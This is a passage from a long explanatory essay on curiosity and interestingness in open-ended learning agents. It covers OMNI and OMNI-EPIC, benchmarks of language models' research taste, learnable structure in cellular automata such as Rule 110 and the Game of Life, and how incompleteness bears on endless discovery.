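Whether this would happen depends on how much the agent's learning carries over from one arrangement to the next. An agent that can put a fork anywhere on a table makes no learning progress on another layout, so it moves on. Silverware would occupy an agent indefinitely only if it had to practise each arrangement almost from scratch, or if its designers measured progress on each one separately. In the second case, a single improvement would be counted again for every arrangement it helps with. Compression progress is less prone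 to this problem, because a compressor that has found the general rule gains little from the next example. Rule 110, as Byrnes imagines it, is a more serious case than silverware because its patterns are supposed to get deeper, not just different.

Zhang and colleagues argue that attempts to write a formula for interest that leaves out the pointless tasks have consistently failed. They attribute the failures to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, may produce many solutions that look different but are all trivial. The seeds and encryption keys in Looks and Yudkowsky's examples show the same problem, because saving bits stops being a fair sign of discovery once an agent looks for the easiest bits to save.

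This is a generalisation from past failures and doesn't prove that no formula could work. Zhang and colleagues also apply it to their own proposal. They expect any model of interestingness to show faults once something optimises against it. For example, a program trained to invent tasks that the model rates highly might end up inventing tasks that people don't find interesting. They propose to keep collecting human judgements and retraining the model on them, much as companies train chatbots on human feedback. They think a model has the advantage that people can correct it without having to define interest, and they quote the American judge Potter Stewart: "I know it when I see it".

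### How OMNI chooses a task

In OMNI, learning progress is not a reward. The agent gets an ordinary reward for completing the task in front of it, and learning progress helps to decide which task that is. At intervals the program tests the agent on the tasks and records its success rate on each, corrected for how often an agent acting at random would succeed. It then updates two running averages:

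recent ← (1 − a) · recent + a · latest success rate

gradual ← (1 − a) · gradual + a · recent

The constant a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the averages move. The gradual average smooths the recent one, so it lags behind, and the gap between them measures how fast the agent's performance is changing. If a is 0.1 and the agent goes from never succeeding at a task to succeeding half the time, then after ten tests the recent average is 0.326 and the gradual one is 0.151, a gap of about 0.17. After fifty tests, both are close to 0.5 and the gap is only 0.01. OMNI also adjusts both averages so that changes at low success rates count for more, because early successes on a hard task are rare and easy to miss.

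OMNI ignores the sign of the gap, so a falling success rate counts as much as a rising one, and the agent goes back to skills it is losing. It would therefore keep sending an agent back to a skill that the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned.

The language model then labels tasks as interesting or boring. Its prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks the agent already does well, gives a few examples of choosing interesting tasks, and includes a request for help in learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". OMNI multiplies the weight of every task labeled boring by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed the same progress, the boring ones would take up 86% of the agent's practice without the labels and 0.6% with them.

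This is close to the weighted compression progress that Looks proposed in 2010, but nobody has to write down the weights, and the judgment of what is interesting can change as the agent learns. Both methods share a weakness, because the agent gets no practice on a task where it makes no progress, however interesting the task is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can already handle delicate objects but might fail to peel an egg for a long time, even though it only needs more attempts. They suggest using the language model to judge progress as well, and report encouraging preliminary results.

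A fixed penalty also fails when the number of boring tasks can grow without limit. With 15,000 boring tasks instead of 90, all showing equal progress, half of the practice would again go to boring tasks. For an infinite set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues use a different version, in which the language model proposes the tasks itself.

### The experiments

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft, in which an agent must gather materials before it can make tools. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival parts of the game and kept 15 tasks, which they counted as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting a specific number of pieces of wood between 2 and 10, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks that the agent always failed. They used GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting.

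The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Chains of up to five instructions gave 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 was the judge. In the first two tests, an agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The third test took place in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. There, the agent had to succeed more than 60% of the time. Each figure below is the median of ten runs.

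| Result | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI: average success on all tasks | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.75% |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

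Uniform sampling picks every task equally often, so in Crafter the agent spent about 91% of its practice on tasks it could not do. Sampling by learning progress skipped those tasks, which accounts for most of the improvement in the total number of tasks learned. It also tripled the number of interesting tasks learned. The boring tasks slowed this agent down but didn't trap it. However, a list of 90 boring tasks can't show what an endless list would do.

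OMNI's agent also seems to have learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, even though it hardly practised them. In Crafter, an agent has to gather materials repeatedly to make better tools, so it could learn "collect five wood" while practising harder tasks.

In the kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The other two agents got random tasks, such as picking up and breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too hard. OMNI's lead in the kitchen may therefore come largely from easier tasks, so it is weak evidence about interest.

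### Did the researchers build in the answer?

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues largely defined what was interesting themselves. They chose the 15 interesting tasks, made the boring ones by changing a number, and gave the language model examples of how to choose. The experiment then tested whether the model could spot the repeats. A short rule could do that too, by skipping any task that differs from a mastered one only in a number. Zhang and colleagues also compared the model with an "oracle" they had built to give ideal verdicts, and found almost no difference in results. They take this as evidence that the model judges well. It also means that people could supply the right verdicts in these environments without a language model, so the experiments can't show that written rules for interest fail.

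Two further versions of the Crafter test make the result a little more general. In one, the boring tasks combined two interesting ones, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. In the other, they were interesting tasks reworded with synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". OMNI won both times. A rule about numbers would fail here, but a language model doesn't need a new rule for each kind of repetition, which helps if nobody knows in advance what the repetitions will look like.

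The totals that count every task equally are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of which tasks matter. OMNI came out ahead on those too, which suggests that the verdicts sped up learning in general and didn't just steer the agent towards tasks the researchers liked. But if human judgement helps because it finds tasks that lead to other tasks, then it is a way to speed up learning, and a better estimate of future learning progress might do the same without any human data.

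None of the three environments contains people, and nobody tested whether a model of interestingness would send an agent to study them.

### Tasks written as code

OMNI's language models are now several generations old, and the system is best seen as the start of a line of work. Its direct successor is *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024). OMNI's language model chose or proposed tasks inside an existing world, while OMNI-EPIC's also writes the code for the world, the reward and the stopping conditions. For a task such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, the code creates the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress across and ends the attempt if the agent falls off.

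OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. To get a new task, it picks one from the archive at random, finds the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for something new and learnable. A second language model turns the description into code, with up to five attempts to repair errors. A check then compares the finished task with its closest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Faldor and colleagues added this check because the model proposing tasks is given only a small part of the archive, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one. They compare it to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see if it's already been done.

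For now the code runs in a single physics simulator, where a small robot can move, turn and jump. But the programming language can express any computation, so in principle the system could generate logic puzzles, mathematics problems or Rule 110. Faldor and colleagues warn that a search through so many environments could produce trivial or redundant ones forever, such as kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. OMNI-EPIC's endless supply of environments could therefore become a sink, and the system relies on the judgement of language models to keep the agent out of it. If the models that propose and check the tasks learned from similar text, they may share blind spots, and the checking models would then miss some of the proposing models' mistakes.

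### What helps a human learn may not help a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. In their view, it relies on what a human would want to learn next, which may be wrong for a machine that learns differently and already knows different things. They allow that all general intelligences might eventually agree on what is interesting. But they don't think anyone can assume that today's language models are already close to such a shared view, especially when the open-ended process is meant to reach general intelligence.

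They add that a language model can't look inside itself to see what it is about to understand, so it has to judge data from outside. They also expect real open-endedness to lead into areas that human intuition has not explored, where a language model may be unable to tell promising directions from dead ends.

The first objection is only partly fair to OMNI. The system measures the agent's own learning progress, and the language model is given a record of what the agent can and can't do. GPT-4 proposed finding a coffee machine, which would teach an adult human nothing, because the agent had trouble recognising objects. The objection applies better to the factor of 0.001. If a task looks dull to people but would teach the agent a great deal, it loses almost all its weight, and its value may never be discovered.

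The two sides also disagree about what interest is for. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define it as a forecast of future compression progress, and they have theorems about when past progress supports such a forecast. On this definition, human taste is one forecasting method among others, and a machine should drop it as soon as it finds a better one. Zhang and colleagues want tasks to be worthwhile as well as new, and a forecast of compression progress doesn't measure whether a task is worthwhile. If a machine made rapid progress for a thousand years on patterns of no use to anyone, Herrmann and Schmidhuber would count it as a success, but Zhang and colleagues would not. Evidence about learning speed can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what the builders want the machine to do.

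### Human purposes among all possible programs

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, whose numbering scheme gives Rule 110 its name, reaches a similar conclusion to Zhang and colleagues by a different argument. In the 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram proposed a "principle of computational equivalence", the idea that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other. A brain, a storm and a row of cells following Rule 110 would all be equal in this respect. Wolfram has since argued that people are set apart by their particular history, which gives them their goals, and that these goals determine which few of the countless possible programs they find interesting.

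Zhang and colleagues think interestingness is real but too hard to put into a formula. Wolfram thinks there is nothing for a formula to measure, because a program is interesting only in relation to somebody's purposes. Prime numbers, for example, became much more interesting to banks once cryptographers had built codes on them, though the numbers themselves had not changed.

The principle concerns which computations a system can perform, while learning progress depends on how quickly a bounded learner can find regularities in what the system does. Of two equally powerful automata, one may produce recognisable moving shapes and the other output that a learner can't tell from noise. So a curious machine could still strongly prefer some programs to others, and Wolfram's argument gives only a reason to doubt that its preferences would match ours.

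Human purposes don't rule out automata either. Wolfram has studied them for decades, and hobbyists still search the Game of Life for new patterns. The training data of a model trained on human writing very likely covers both, and the model might well rate Rule 110 as worth some of the agent's time. People would object to an agent that studied nothing else, so the model has to detect when the agent has spent enough time on automata.

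### How much of our taste do language models have?

Taking a sense of what is interesting from human text works only if the model learns it. Researchers have recently begun to test whether models learn this for scientific research, where "taste" means judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared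 with 50% for guessing. Almost all the other models scored within the range of chance.

Some of the models' errors have little to do with taste. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer.

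How much the researchers agreed with each other matters just as much for OMNI. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Discussing their preferences and keeping only those held with strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only large differences in score raised it further. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Experts in a single small field may therefore have no shared sense of what is interesting for a model to learn, except where one proposal is clearly better than the other.

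Newer models do not seem to be catching up. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* (2026) that once one shortcut is removed, scores on TASTE decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models, until they fall below chance, which is about 50%. A model that reliably scored below chance would have consistent preferences that ran against the researchers', and Mowshowitz suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research. With 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so a trend across many models is better evidence than any single result.

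Other studies also find consistent preferences in models that people don't share. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and current results and asked them to choose what to do next. Some of the models' choices consistently differed from those of the human authors, and different models partly agreed on these alternatives. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the human authors' choices as correct, so the models' alternatives might reflect something those authors missed.

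*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence against that. It showed six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that people in each field published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the field but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. But human experts may undervalue ideas that are foreign to them, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber worry.

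Models may do better when they can look things up. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten models on 300 articles from six disciplines. Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored roughly 20 to 33 without tools and 47 to 52 with structured tools, which raised their grade from E to D.

These tests are much harder than the one in Crafter, where the model only had to see that collecting seven pieces of wood is hardly different from collecting six. Language models can probably keep an agent away from endless silverware. But deciding whether to spend another year on Rule 110 is more like choosing between two research proposals, a task on which the best model in TASTE did only slightly better than chance.

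## Whether cellular automata keep yielding new patterns

Once an agent knows the rule, another year on Rule 110 would teach it nothing more if it had unlimited time to compute. On a ring of 64 cells, where the last cell is a neighbour of the first, a short program that applies the rule table needs only 92 bits of data to reproduce a run of a million steps: 8 bits for the table, 64 for the starting row and about 20 for the number of steps.

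A limited learner can store the same 92 bits and still not know what row 1,000,000 looks like, because it can't do that much calculation. It has to look for shortcuts. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a small shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A learner that knows this needs only one division to work out that an undisturbed glider will be 250,000 cells away after a million steps. The glider's speed follows from the rule, but the learner still has to derive it or learn it by watching gliders.

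Rule 110 also has gliders, though they would be hard to guess from the rule. According to *Computation and Universality* (2013), Matthew Cook catalogued gliders lettered A to H and a "gun" that keeps producing more of them, and collisions between gliders can produce every type of glider. Cook suggested the name "LeftLife" because he found the behaviour similar to that of the Game of Life. A limited learner would have to learn the gliders, their speeds and the results of their collisions, and it is unclear whether it would ever finish.

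### Endless questions

Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, a property called universality. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how to turn a computation into a starting row. It first translates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a simpler system that only deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds symbols at the end. It then translates that system into a starting row for Rule 110, with a repeating pattern of gliders on the left, the data in the middle and another repeating pattern on the right. Collisions between gliders carry out the computation. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the machine halts. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) fills in some details that Cook left out, such as how to read the result back from the cells.

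No program can tell for every Turing machine whether it will halt, so no program can tell for every starting row of Rule 110 whether those 14 bits will appear. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram makes the same point about whether a pattern will die out, start repeating or grow forever. However many facts about gliders a learner collects, some questions about Rule 110 will remain unanswered.

This result is weaker than it sounds for an agent rewarded by learning progress. Cook's construction needs an endless row, but a ring of 64 cells has only 2⁶⁴ possible rows, about 18 billion billion, so it must eventually repeat. The unanswerable questions also give the agent no feedback when the answer is no. The agent can see the 14 bits if they appear, but no amount of watching will confirm that they never will. It can instead ask whether they appear within a million steps, but it can answer that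 by running the automaton.

Universality also concerns specially prepared starting rows. Someone could encode a chess program or a weather model in the starting row, and a learner could then study chess or weather by watching Rule 110. But most of what it learned would come from the encoded program. An agent that starts from random rows has no guarantee of seeing anything so rich.

### Irreducibility and partial shortcuts

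Wolfram calls the lack of shortcuts computational irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* defines a process as irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to go through all million steps. Universality is a good reason to expect something like this from Rule 110. Early versions of Cook's translation slowed the simulated computer down exponentially, but Cook reports that Neary and Woods reduced the slowdown to polynomial. A general shortcut for computing distant rows drastically faster would therefore drastically speed up every computation, which is known to be impossible.

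Irreducibility prevents a learner from finding one shortcut that predicts everything, but it doesn't guarantee that there are patterns to learn. If the only way to predict a feature is to run the automaton, that feature is noise to a learner without the time to run it. A curious agent needs to keep finding new partial shortcuts.

Wolfram claims in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that cellular automata do keep yielding new patterns, because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that we can predict without simulating every detail. He says science progresses by finding more and more of these pockets. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he again claims that there are infinitely many pockets, to explain why science is possible at all. But in *A New Kind of Science* he says that many systems have perhaps only a small, superficial amount of reducibility,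 and that we can't expect our methods of perception and analysis to find further regularities in them. Both claims could be true if there are infinitely many pockets but most of them are too hard to find or save too little effort.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found shortcuts by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks, treating some kinds of block as the same, and checking whether the simplified blocks followed a fixed rule of their own. Rule 146, for instance, looks random. But if we group its cells in threes and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which any stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends. This loses the small details but makes the rest easy to predict. They simplified 240 of the 256 rules that work on a single row of 0s and 1s with nearest neighbours. Rule 30 was one of the 16 they couldn't simplify, and they don't know whether more computing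 power would have helped.

For Rule 110, they found more to simplify as they made the blocks larger:

| Cells per block | Possible blocks | Reduction in kinds of block | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 128 | 6 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 256 | 22 | 8.6% |
| 9 | 512 | 67 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 181 | 17.7% |
| 11 | 2,048 | 463 | 22.6% |

They expect this to continue with larger blocks, which would provide a small but endless supply of regularities. A longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, explains where such savings come from. Rule 110 can't produce certain sequences, such as 01010, so they can appear only in the starting row and a learner can ignore them after that. At each block size this reduces the work by a constant factor, but it doesn't help with the questions that no program can answer. The discovery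 is also of the same kind every time, so an agent that had already worked through blocks of six to eleven cells might learn as little from blocks of twelve as from another arrangement of forks and knives.

### Measuring what a limited learner can find

To say how much structure an automaton offers, we need a measure that separates structure from noise and takes the learner's limits into account. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose one. Let X be data from some source, and consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit T. Each program has a cost in bits, made up of its own length |P| and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. Call the cheapest program P*. It minimises

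|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The rest of the total description length, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to a learner with that much time.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every sequence is equally likely") predicts them as well as any other. A row of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator is much like coin tosses for any learner limited to polynomial time. In Looks's thought experiment, looking up the seed saves an agent many bits, but nearly all of the saving is a reduction in entropy. The agent's model hardly grows, since it only has to include the short generator.

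They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get longer, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. This is the closest thing to a proof that a limited learner can have an endless supply of structure. But the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, so making the data a thousand times as long might add only about ten bits of structure, multiplied by some constant. The proof also doesn't identify any particular source of such data, so we can't use it to determine whether Rule 110 is one.

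No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how many bits of structure each had learned. A rough estimate is the area between the network's error curve during training and the curve's final level. For example, using invented figures, a network might train on 1,000 rows and need 40 bits to encode each row at first and 20 by the end. If the error falls steadily throughout, the area is about 10,000 bits. If it falls steadily over the first ten rows and then stays level, the area is only about 100 bits, because there was little to learn. If the error never falls, the area is zero. For most of the automaton experiments, they used a slower, more rigorous method, which trains a second network on the first one's output and adds up the differences between their predictions.

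### Three rules of the same length

Their main automaton experiment compared Rules 15, 30 and 54 on rows of 64 cells. They first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row to avoid unusual starting rows. They trained networks of many sizes to predict the row 48 steps after a starting row, without giving them the rows in between, and estimated the structure and noise in 100 million cells of output.

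| Rule | Learnable structure | Apparent noise | The network's error during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | almost none | very high | hardly falls |
| 54 | high | medium | keeps falling slowly |

Networks have little to learn from Rule 15 because each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and every cell has the value that started 48 places to its left. Rule 30 soon produces rows that the networks can't predict at all. Rule 54 produces gliders and collisions, which a network can learn about gradually.

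All three rules take 8 bits to write down, and running each for 48 steps takes the same amount of computation. So a curious agent with access to automata still has to find the ones that produce a mixture of order and disorder, and most of the rules it tries may be more like Rule 15 or Rule 30.

How much an agent can learn also depends on what it tries to predict. In another experiment, a network learned to predict Rule 30 perfectly over eight steps but was less accurate at working backwards from the final row to the first. In a third experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row. The network had to work out which values the hidden cells could have, ruling some out as it saw more of the result. It learned more structure when more cells were hidden, but the computation it needed grew exponentially. So an agent that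 had given up on predicting Rule 30 over 48 steps could still learn from it by trying easier tasks, at least until it had mastered those.

### When the learner can afford to simulate

A better learner usually finds more structure in the same data, but with an automaton it can find less. Finzi and colleagues tested this with Rule 54 over 64 steps. Some of their networks had to predict the final row directly. Others wrote out every fourth row and could use each one to work out the next.

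With little computation, the direct networks did better. With more, their predictions improved and the estimated structure increased, presumably because they were learning more kinds of glider and collision. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly became the better choice, and the estimated structure fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple solution of applying the rule over and over. A learner that can do this no longer needs any knowledge of gliders. Writing out only one, three or seven intermediate rows didn't help.

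An agent rewarded for compression progress would get a large reward at this moment, because the total description of the data also becomes much shorter. After that, the agent would have little left to gain from predicting runs of this size. A learner slightly too weak to simulate an automaton may therefore stay interested in it longer than a stronger one. Finzi and colleagues regard this as an unusual case. They expect more computation to keep revealing more structure in natural data, because no realistic learner would have enough computation to simulate the world from the laws of physics.

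The experiment probably makes automata look harder to exhaust than they are. Predicting a row of Rule 54 by brute force over 48 steps takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 look-ups in the table. The largest networks in the comparison of the three rules did far more arithmetic than that for each prediction, since they had nine layers and, judging by their dimensions, about 28 million parameters. The hard part was fitting 48 successive steps into nine layers. An agent that can write and run its own programs doesn't have this problem, because once it knows the table, it can predict every row with a few lines of code, without noticing any gliders.

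Such an agent would need much larger problems to stay interested in prediction. If it can update a billion cells a second, it can run 1,000 cells for a million steps in one second, so it will need shortcuts only for larger runs or under stricter time limits. Runs can always be made larger, but the agent can check a prediction only if the result has been computed. It would therefore have to spend, say, a week producing results and then try to learn to predict them in a second. That could work, and the agent could make the runs longer whenever it got too good at predicting them.

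It is less certain whether the longer runs would teach the agent anything new. Finzi and colleagues expect that as the Game of Life board gets larger, a limited learner has to know about more and more kinds of pattern, without limit. They haven't proved this, and they think a proof would be difficult because a small change to the rule can destroy the patterns. On a larger board, the agent might instead see only more copies of the gliders it already knew.

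The agent could change the rule instead. It would soon exhaust the 256 simplest rules, only 88 of which are really different if we ignore mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1. But if each cell's next state depends on two neighbours on either side instead of one, there are 2³², or more than four billion, rules. An agent that had studied a thousand of these might get better at finding gliders in the next one, and would then learn less from each new rule. A new rule gives the agent more to learn only if what it learned from the others isn't already enough to handle it.

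### Half a century of the Game of Life

People have studied the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, for more than fifty years and are still finding new things in it. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of them are. The rule is well known and any computer can run it, yet *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) answered a question that enthusiasts had been asking since the early days.

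The question was whether there are oscillators of every period. An oscillator is a pattern that returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps, called its period. For example, three live cells in a line alternate between horizontal and vertical, so they have period 2. Simulation doesn't answer the question, because someone first has to think of a pattern to simulate. Even a square of 10 by 10 cells has about 10³⁰ possible patterns. At 50,000 a second, which an ordinary computer can manage, trying them all would take roughly 800 quadrillion years.

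The enthusiasts knew early on that only finitely many periods could be missing. They reasoned that some arrangement of cells must be able to turn a glider through 90 degrees and then repair itself, even if it had to build a computer to do so. Enough of these reflectors could send gliders around a loop of any sufficiently large size. David Buckingham made this practical in 1996, using a different moving pattern, and covered every period from 61 upwards. In 2013 Mike Playle found the Snark, a reflector small and quick enough to work for every period from 43 upwards.

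The proof for the Snark takes a few lines. Four Snarks send a glider around a rectangle whose sides are n and m diagonal cells long. The glider needs four steps per cell and loses two steps at each corner, so one lap takes

4(2n + 2m) + 8 = 8(n + m + 1)

steps. With eight evenly spaced gliders in the loop, the whole pattern repeats every n + m + 1 steps. For period 100, one can choose n = 49 and m = 50.

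Snark loops show that an endless supply of patterns can contain very little to learn. There are infinitely many of them, but once a learner knows the formula, a loop with period 101 is no more interesting than one with period 100.

No single method covered the periods below 43. At the turn of the millennium, twelve periods were still missing, nine of them below 43, and enthusiasts found the remaining ones in very different ways. Jason Summers discovered an infinite repeating pattern with period 38 in 2000, but nobody could hold a finite piece of it together until 2022, when David Raucci did so with a stabilising pattern that somebody else had discovered. Luka Okanishi got period 23 in 2019 by modifying another enthusiast's near miss from 2015. Mitchell Riley found period 19 in 2023 with a program that tries out ways of surrounding an active pattern with stable ones. The last was period 41,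 found in July 2023 through a search for patterns that can reflect gliders only as long as more gliders keep arriving.

So a community of limited learners kept making real discoveries about an automaton for half a century, long after they knew its rule perfectly. But most of these discoveries were about how to build or find things. They therefore suggest an endless supply of discoveries mainly for agents that set themselves tasks, as Schmidhuber's PowerPlay does, and not for agents rewarded only for predicting what they see.

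A faster searcher might also have settled this question in much less than fifty years. How hard it is to answer depends heavily on the rule. Enthusiasts had proved by 1997 that every period exists if live cells also survive with no neighbours or one. The answer for another automaton, in which live cells survive with four neighbours as well, came in 2010.

Brown and colleagues list problems that were still open in 2023 after the question was answered, including which speeds a moving pattern can have and how small an oscillator of each period can be. For oscillators in which every cell changes with the full period, Nico Brown had a construction for all periods from 949 up, but hardly anything was known about shorter periods, and nobody knew whether period 7 was possible.

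People chose these problems, and they have changed their minds about what counts. Putting an oscillator of period 3 next to one of period 4 makes a pattern of period 12, but enthusiasts never accepted this because no cell in the pattern has period 12. If the two oscillators touch so that at least one cell has period 12, the pattern now counts as a proper oscillator, though enthusiasts once considered such combinations "too boring to count". An agent without this taste could still make progress on the Game of Life, but it might spend its time on combinations that enthusiasts would have skipped.

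## Whether mathematics and generated puzzles keep yielding new patterns

Logicians proved in the 1930s that nobody can finish mathematics, so there will always be more truths to find. But a curious agent gets a reward for learning a truth only if that truth contains a regularity the agent didn't already know.

### Why nobody can finish mathematics

Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), contains basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Every such system contains a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. That statement can be added as a new axiom, but the theorem applies to the enlarged system too, so it also contains a statement that it can't decide.

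Alan Turing's result about halting leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove that a program runs forever whenever it does. To find out whether a given program halts, we could run it while searching through all the system's proofs. Eventually the program would stop or we would find a proof that it never does. But Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so some programs must run forever without the system being able to prove it.

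People can still settle particular cases. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) mentions a group of volunteers who analysed about 180 million Turing machines to find out how long a machine with five internal states can run before halting when it starts on a blank tape. The answer is 47,176,870 steps. The same question can be asked for any number of states, but any fixed list of true axioms is enough to prove the answer for only finitely many of those numbers.

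An agent gets no reward from a question it can never answer, just as it learns nothing by waiting for a 14-bit pattern that never appears in Rule 110. Incompleteness can supply learning progress only if the agent gains something by adding axioms.

### How a new axiom shortens proofs

An agent that adopts a stronger formal system could gain enormously shorter proofs of some theorems it could already prove, as Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 shows. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem whose shortest proof has some length n in the stronger system but is longer than f(n) in the weaker one. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding a single unprovable axiom is enough to produce this speed-up.

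In their argument, S is the old system and A is a statement that S cannot prove. Suppose some computable function f limited the speed-up, so that any theorem of S with a proof of n symbols using A also had a proof of at most f(n) symbols without A. Let B be any statement.

1. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a proof only slightly longer than the statement itself.
2. If S can prove "A or B" at all, it must therefore have a proof below a length that we can calculate, and a program could check every proof up to that length.
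3. S proves "A or B" exactly when S together with "not A" proves B. So the program could decide what this second system proves.
4. No program can do that for a consistent system containing arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

An agent that stores theorems and proofs could save space by adding unprovable statements as axioms. If an axiom of 100 bits shortened a proof from 1,000,000 bits to 1,000, the agent would save 998,900 bits. This is a loose form of compression progress, since the agent keeps the theorem but not the original proof. The agent can always add another unprovable statement, so in principle it could keep saving bits forever.

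But an agent can save space only on proofs it has already stored, and it would never have stored a proof too long to write down. The largest speed-ups matter more to an agent rewarded for proving things within a time limit, because a new axiom can make a theorem provable in the time allowed. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of an inference whose proof takes about a page in a stronger logic, but in the usual logic would need more symbols than the universe could hold.

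The theorems that Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument guarantees are also very dull. Anyone who accepts A can prove "A or B" immediately, without learning anything about B.

The agent also needs a way to reject false axioms. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent rewarded only for short proofs would do best to adopt 0 = 1 as an axiom and prove every statement in a few lines. It could learn to avoid that axiom, but it has no general test for subtler contradictions. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

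### Twenty-two million answers

A program that adds pairs of numbers can produce new true statements forever, but nobody would expect it to learn much from them. The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in 2024, better tests how much there is to learn from a large collection of mathematical facts.

The project studied magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. The integers with subtraction are an example. A magma may satisfy laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which uses the operation twice. There are 4,694 laws that use it at most four times, and the participants wanted to know whether each law implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. No program can answer every question of this kind for laws of every length, but by April 2025 the participants had answered all of these and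 checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

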